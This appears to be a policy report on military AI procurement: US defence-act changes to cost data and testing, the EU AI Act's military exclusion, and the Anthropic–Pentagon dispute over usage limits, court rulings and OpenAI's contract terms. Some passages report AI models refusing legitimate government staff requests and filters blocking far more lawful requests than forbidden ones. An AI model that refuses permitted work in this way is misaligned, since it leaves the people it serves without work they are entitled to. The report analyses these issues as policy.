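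Newer suppliers got further relief. GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a provision that lets "nontraditional" contractors, those that do little conventional Pentagon business, supply their recent price history instead of certified data. That history is of little use if the company has always charged too much. Toh and Ayoub add that in "other transaction" agreements the legal definition of "nontraditional" is so broad that prime contractors often qualify. But Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025) points out that a senior contracting official must approve the act's exemptions for such companies.

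Congress also made commercial products the default choice. Officials who want something else must now justify it with market research, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*. This matters for AI because contracts for commercial items don't require certified cost data. Since the 1990s, Congress has let the Pentagon count military products as commercial if they are "of a type" the public uses. The Pentagon has applied the exemption to Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anduril's sea drones, although both need features that civilian customers rarely want.

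Cost data affect safety only indirectly. Their main purpose is to keep prices fair, though a breakdown of labour costs might show that a supplier had budgeted very little for testing. The testing provisions affect safety more directly, and Congress appears to have changed them less than critics feared.

Morgan Lewis explains that each armed service will have an alternative route that uses a single set of objectives for developmental and operational testing. For the drone software, the supplier's laboratory tests and the army's field trial might both measure how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The army could then combine the results instead of starting again. The danger is that officials will choose objectives that suit a laboratory and leave out jamming or camouflage. According to Field, eligible projects get access to the alternative routes but no guarantee of using them, so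 how much the routes are used depends largely on the Pentagon.

Congress also raised the research spending at which a programme counts as a "major system" from $115 million to $275 million, according to HKA, a consulting firm. Fewer programmes will therefore face the extra legal requirements for major systems. But in 2025 Congress began requiring the Pentagon to tell the defence committees whenever it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has to describe the weapon, give its reasons and say how long the waiver will last.

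Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 bill by early December 2026. A House version listed on BillSponsor includes a provision on deputy directors for the Pentagon's operational testing office, which suggests that its sponsors expect the office to survive Hegseth's cuts.

### How the EU came to exclude military AI

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter requirements on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal already excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia proposed excluding national security as well when it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It argued that international law was a better framework for AI used with lethal force, and that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

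Civil society groups tried to narrow both exclusions. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by ECNL, a legal group that defends civil society, proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and requiring governments to justify each national security exemption as necessary and proportionate. Seven other organisations signed or endorsed the paper. ECNL saw the Act's requirements as basic, since they mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and meets its specification, and thought it risky to drop them where mistakes matter most.

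EU member states succeeded in keeping security and defence out of the EU's AI regulation. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. On November 18, 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A negotiator for the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* also attributed the exemptions in the Council's text to the wishes of a number of member states.

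The final Act excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved, so private companies that supply such systems also benefit. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that exempting private companies conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which limited the national security exception to activities that governments carry out without private companies. The court has not yet ruled on this question for the AI Act.

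### Products with military and civilian uses

The word "exclusively" limits how much the exclusion helps suppliers. The Act doesn't apply to drone software that an army uses only to find enemy vehicles, but if its supplier sells the same software to a police force to follow cars, that use has to meet the Act's rules. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, says in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act.

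Vogiatzoglou expects that a company selling to both markets will need two versions of its product, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. Keeping a separate version just to avoid the Act may not be profitable, so some suppliers may prefer to build a single version that complies. The Act could then improve military products that it does not cover.

Critics worry more about products that start out military. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Besliu that a check at the point of civilian sale comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the company gathered its data and trained the model. Gambula replied that military systems already have to meet purchasing, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may be strict, but they serve a different purpose. An army might accept a high rate of false alarms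 from software that watches for attackers, but the same rate would be a serious fault in software that watches a railway station.

The problem is practical because some companies work in both the defence and civil markets. The EU's defence research fund supports AI projects involving the Spanish company Indra and Germany's Hensoldt. Indra markets one AI product, IndraMind, for both defence and civil infrastructure. Besliu found that no EU institution tracks what happens to AI from these projects after the funding ends.

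### Later requests from industry

European defence companies have since asked for relief from many EU rules, but the AI Act has not been a priority for all of them. In May 2025 Germany's aerospace and defence associations, BDLI and BDSV, published their *Position paper on the Defence Omnibus*, a list of demands for a package of simpler EU defence rules. They wanted exemptions from rules on chemicals, environmental assessments and sustainability reports, but did not mention the AI Act, perhaps because its military exclusion already gave them most of what they needed. They also asked buyers to describe what a product should achieve instead of writing detailed technical specifications. That would give engineers more freedom, but it could make safety requirements harder to test if buyers became vague about acceptable error rates.

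The European Commission published its package the following month. Its *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) restated the AI Act's military exclusion without proposing to widen it. The Commission also reminded governments that they could set up regulatory sandboxes for high-risk systems with military uses. In these sandboxes, companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to simplify the Act for companies. According to Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions and risk-based approach.

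A lobbying request that matches a later result may not have caused it. In the German paper, BDLI and BDSV asked for framework agreements, which set terms for repeated purchases, to last ten years instead of seven. A month later the Commission's package included ten-year agreements, but the Commission traced the idea to a proposal it had published in March 2024.

### Would governments have done it anyway?

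The cost-data changes come fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for regulatory capture. The public has an interest in fair prices, officials now receive less certified information, and suppliers wanted that result. Supporters can argue that lighter paperwork will attract more companies, which would lower prices, but nobody can judge this until the rules have been in use for some time. The testing changes are weaker evidence of capture, because Congress added oversight as well as flexibility and the effect depends on how the armed services use that flexibility.

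The main difficulty is showing that lobbying caused the changes, since many officials and legislators wanted the same ones as the suppliers. The Pentagon blamed the cost-data law for slow contracting and promised to rely more on competition. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Summary* (2025) argues that slow programmes raise costs and create waste. The full Republican-led committee said in its *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary* that it had spared smaller programmes excessive burdens "without sacrificing transparency on critical contracts".

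These beliefs are also older than the present AI companies. Toh and Mullins describe how, from the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly handed technology development to private firms because it expected competition to produce results faster and more cheaply. It also gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. Officials with less expertise have more reason to accept a supplier's account of which rules cause delay. Past lobbying may have helped create this reliance on suppliers, but that can't be determined from this year's lobbying totals.

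The AI Act's exclusion grew wider between the first draft and the final text, which moved the law away from the public interest as ECNL defined it. But the available records mostly show governments asking for the wider exclusion. They have an obvious motive, since few want an EU regulator overseeing their armies and spies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across its sample of countries. One group of companies is unlikely to have arranged them all.

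Companies may still have had influence that isn't recorded in the minutes, since they can persuade their own ministries before the ambassadors meet. France, home to the AI developer Mistral, warned in November 2023 that companies might relocate if the EU did not allow wider use of surveillance technologies. France was using companies' interests as an argument, but the warning doesn't establish that the companies asked it to.

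The effect of lobbying is easier to see where suppliers and officials want different things. Drafts of the American act would have given the government stronger rights to technical data and to repair its own equipment. Hegseth had told the Army in 2025 to seek repair rights in its contracts. Defence trade associations opposed the repair provisions, arguing that they would expose companies' intellectual property, and Congress dropped them. Suppliers did not win everything, since Congress also dropped the Senate's blanket exemptions for newer companies, but the removal of the repair provisions is the best sign in the act that lobbying changed the result.

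Even there, outsiders can see that the repair rights were removed but not who persuaded the negotiators to remove them. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* reports that leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text themselves, without a formal conference committee. The loss of these rights matters for safety as well as cost, because an army that can't get technical data may have to ask the supplier why, for example, its drone software mistakes buses for troop carriers.

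## Can a supplier set and enforce limits on military use?

A supplier can limit military use through its own terms, even where the law allows more. Anthropic tried this with its model, Claude, and the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its networks. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government treated the company lawfully, but both accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

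### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic dropped many of its usual restrictions for the armed forces. By January 2026 its terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system could choose and attack a target without a person's decision.

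Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone-location records, shopping histories and other personal data. Analysts might need weeks to turn that data into a profile of one person, but a model could do it for millions of people. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended.

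The weapons ban resembles an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain speed. In a January email to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented both limits as coming from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A supplier is well placed to give such a warning, and a buyer can check it by testing the model. But a limit based on reliability should end once the model is reliable enough, so it would fit better in a specification with an error rate than in a permanent ban.

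The surveillance ban is harder to defend on technical grounds, because Claude might be very good at surveillance. The ban rests mainly on a judgement about what a democratic government should do to its own citizens. Many people may share that judgement, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says such decisions belong to elected officials.

### Why the Pentagon refused

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wanted access to the company's models for every lawful purpose, the policy he had set in his January memo.

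Michael also objected on practical grounds, saying that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Commanders can't plan around such an exception as they could a flat ban, because they don't know in advance whether they will get it. If his account is right, Anthropic's offer of flexibility made its terms worse for the military. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

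Michael has also said that law and Pentagon policy already ruled out the uses Anthropic feared. If so, accepting the two limits would have restricted the military little further. The Pentagon objected mostly to a company setting them.

### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, the most important of which was Palantir's Maven Smart System. In July 2025 Anthropic won its own agreement with the Pentagon. Both limits applied throughout, and a Pentagon security agency still gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

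The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI site. The Pentagon wanted every restriction removed. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft wording for three months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. This second threat conflicted with the first because it treated Anthropic as indispensable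 to the military rather than a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and went further, forbidding any company that did business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal paperwork followed on March 3, under two different laws. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

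### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law required a different one. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation and the wider bans. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

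The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that this means covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and does not mention an adversary. A court could therefore reject the first designation and accept the second without contradicting itself.

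The courts' views of the facts are harder to reconcile. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, gave three main reasons for considering Claude a risk: Anthropic trains restrictions into it, these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

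The record in Lin's case makes these incidents look less serious. The government's briefs repeatedly cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial Claude had refused some staff requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An Anthropic executive had asked another vendor about Claude's use in the military operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

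Lin also had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Michael had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

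The majority's reasoning is still partly persuasive. The Pentagon could not predict from an unrestricted contract alone how a model would respond to an unusual order, because the developer's training also affects the response. But other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same concern would apply to them. The ruling distinguishes Anthropic mainly because it refused a term that the Pentagon considered essential.

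The courts also disagreed on free speech. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as leaving the balance of risks to "the President and the Secretary of War".

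Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and noted the lack of evidence of malice, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Frazier (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words showed it had other threats in mind.

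On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice the law requires. The law lets him delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the majority thought the company had a fair chance to respond afterwards. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

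Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors, and her ruling does not require it to use Claude. The lawsuits are about whether the government may do more to a company than stop buying from it.

### Three ways to limit use

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Tillipman, the procurement scholar, Anthropic wanted explicit bans, while OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. OpenAI also said it would run its own technical controls, which it calls a "safety stack".

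| | Explicit ban | References to existing law | Controls the supplier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who interprets the limit** | Both sides, and they may disagree | The Pentagon, at least at first | The supplier's software and staff |
| **Who can see a breach** | The military and perhaps the integrator | The military and its overseers | The supplier, if requests pass through its systems |
| **What the supplier can do** | Complain, sue or end the contract | Complain, sue or end the contract | Block the request |
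| **Main weakness** | The supplier may never learn of a breach | The government can change many of the rules | The buyer can demand their removal |

Anthropic's ban was clear, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "purely contractual". Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to track protesters, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak, a news report or a partner company.

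OpenAI's references to law avoid an argument over who is in charge, which helps explain why the Pentagon accepted them. They also give the company less control over how the military uses its model. For example, a promise to follow Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". If that wording works as the company says, the older version of the directive would still govern the use of its model after the update that President Trump ordered in June. The military would then have to follow different rules for different suppliers. But the full contract is not public, so outsiders can't check how the wording works or whether OpenAI's May agreement for classified networks kept it.

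Of the three, only technical controls can stop a forbidden use before it happens. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, it can update the filters that check requests, and staff with security clearances take part. Running in the cloud partly limits use in weapons, because a drone can't reach a distant model when an enemy jams its radio, but the model could still direct drones that have a working link.

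Filters also make mistakes, and when forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests they stop will be legitimate. Suppose military users make 100,000 requests a day, and 10 of those requests break the rules. A filter that catches 99 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others would catch nearly all 10, but it would also stop about 1,000 legitimate requests. This partly supports the Washington court's worry about refusals. Instead of blocking flagged requests automatically, a supplier could ask staff with security clearances to review them, but it would then discover most breaches only afterwards.

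It is also unclear whether the military would have to accept OpenAI's controls blocking a use. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the controls stopped something that "any lawful use" permits. Hegseth's memo calls for models without usage policy constraints, which suggests that the Pentagon would expect its own term to prevail. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". The controls therefore depend on the Pentagon's goodwill or its lack of an equally good alternative.

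Amodei was harsher in an internal memo that leaked in March, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, and the published terms are too short to show whether he was right.

### The word "intentionally"

On March 2, after a public backlash, Altman announced new wording under which OpenAI's system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with laws such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The company also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

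Tillipman argues that "intentionally" could swallow the ban. Three requests show how:

1. An officer asks the model to list everyone who attended a protest in Ohio and where they live. The purpose is to watch Americans, so this is the clearest breach.
2. An analyst asks for everyone in contact with a suspected foreign spy. The model returns profiles of 300 people, 40 of them American. The analyst was looking for foreigners, so the Pentagon could say that any surveillance of the Americans was unintentional.
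3. A month later, a colleague searches the saved results for one of those 40 Americans, using an ordinary database. This search is deliberate, but nobody is using OpenAI's system for it.

Together, the second and third requests produce a profile of an American that an official can look up by name, and the Pentagon could argue that neither request broke the contract. The second request also shows that "intentionally" has more than one meaning. The analyst did not want profiles of Americans but may have known that some would appear. American courts often treat a result as intended if a person was substantially certain it would happen, and on that reading the request might be a breach. In the published wording, OpenAI and the Pentagon do not specify which meaning applies.

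The opening reference to "applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the ban and the law both apply, or that the ban covers only surveillance that is already unlawful, in which case it adds almost nothing. The ban also protects a limited group of people. In surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is generally a citizen or permanent resident, so a foreign student at the Ohio protest might have no protection.

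The Pentagon has a fair reason for wanting the word "intentionally". Almost any search of foreign communications turns up some Americans, so without the word the military could break the contract by accident every day. Surveillance law deals with this through rules on what agencies may keep, search and share after collection, and a contract could do the same. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include results that users could foresee, or requiring set procedures whenever such results appear. In the example, the system might hide the 40 American names until a lawyer approved their release, and record every later search for them.

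### When an integrator delivers the model

All three kinds of limit are weaker when the military gets the model through another company. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Palantir's platform were in its agreement with Palantir, and the Pentagon had a separate contract with Palantir. An officer using the platform might never see Anthropic's terms. If the two contracts differed, the Pentagon could follow its own and leave Palantir to explain the breach to Anthropic.

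The integrator also controls most of what the developer can find out. When Anthropic wanted to know whether the military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid, it asked Palantir. Such a developer has few other ways to check whether customers are following its terms. But Michael's memo cited the company's questions about an operation as evidence that it was a security risk. Other developers have seen what may happen if they ask, and an integrator that wants to keep its Pentagon business has little reason to volunteer the information.

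References to law have a similar problem, because they bind the integrator's customers only if someone repeats them in the integrator's contract. Technical controls work better if every request still goes through the developer's servers. If the integrator runs a copy of the model on a classified network, the developer may no longer see any of the requests, as happened to Anthropic.

### When rivals accept the terms

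Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. After eight companies signed the May agreements, the Pentagon could ask them for what Anthropic had refused to supply. A company's limit can keep its own product out of a use it opposes, but it prevents that use only while no other supplier can meet the need.

Altman told his employees to expect at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A company that fears losing the contract to such a rival has a reason to loosen its own terms first, even if it would prefer to keep them.

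But the refusal did affect one competitor's terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the March changes to OpenAI's contract to this pressure from employees and customers. The changes included a clause that OpenAI had not obtained in its first deal, though it was the one containing the word "intentionally".

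The blacklisting also showed other suppliers what a refusal could cost. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, without the court's protection, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but the rise came after Lin had blocked the measures in March.

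Trade associations representing technology contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. The measures were narrower than Hegseth first announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers said the designation in Lin's case would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. But lawyers were still advising caution after the September ruling, and Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

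Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its models were hard to replace. In April, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a newer model useful for cybersecurity. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. But being hard to replace is also a risk for a supplier. It was the reason Hegseth could consider forcing Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

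The General Services Administration's draft clause for civilian purchasing would also forbid AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The ban would cover technical controls as well as contract terms, and it would apply to every bidder.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, because purchasing contracts were not designed to govern surveillance and lethal force. Both sides' arguments also support legislation. Anthropic complained that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI, which legislators can fix. Michael objected to a company adding restrictions that Congress never passed, and that objection would not apply to limits set by statute.

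If limits on military use were set by law, no supplier could win business by offering to ignore them. They would also apply whether the military used a model directly or through Palantir. One proposal, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, would limit the use of AI in nuclear targeting and lethal strikes. It offers less than Anthropic asked for in one respect, because a senior official could still approve the use of AI in lethal strikes, but it would bind the government whether or not its suppliers agreed.

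Legislators would have to decide what OpenAI's surveillance clause leaves open, including whether the profiles of the 40 Americans count as surveillance, how long an agency may keep them and who may search them. They could also regulate the bulk purchase of personal data, which makes cheap profiling possible whichever AI model an agency uses.

Breaches would be hard to detect even under a statute. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. People secretly profiled by an AI system would face the same difficulty. Congress would need to require the military to keep records of how it uses these models and to open those records to inspectors. Judges may also be reluctant to intervene during a war. In April the Washington court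 refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, partly because of the "active military conflict".

Congress might also permit military uses that a supplier such as Anthropic is unwilling to support. The company could still decline to sell its model for those uses, and it could warn that the model was not reliable enough. The warning would be more persuasive if the law required independent tests before the military used AI to choose targets, because the Pentagon could then check the claim without trusting the company.
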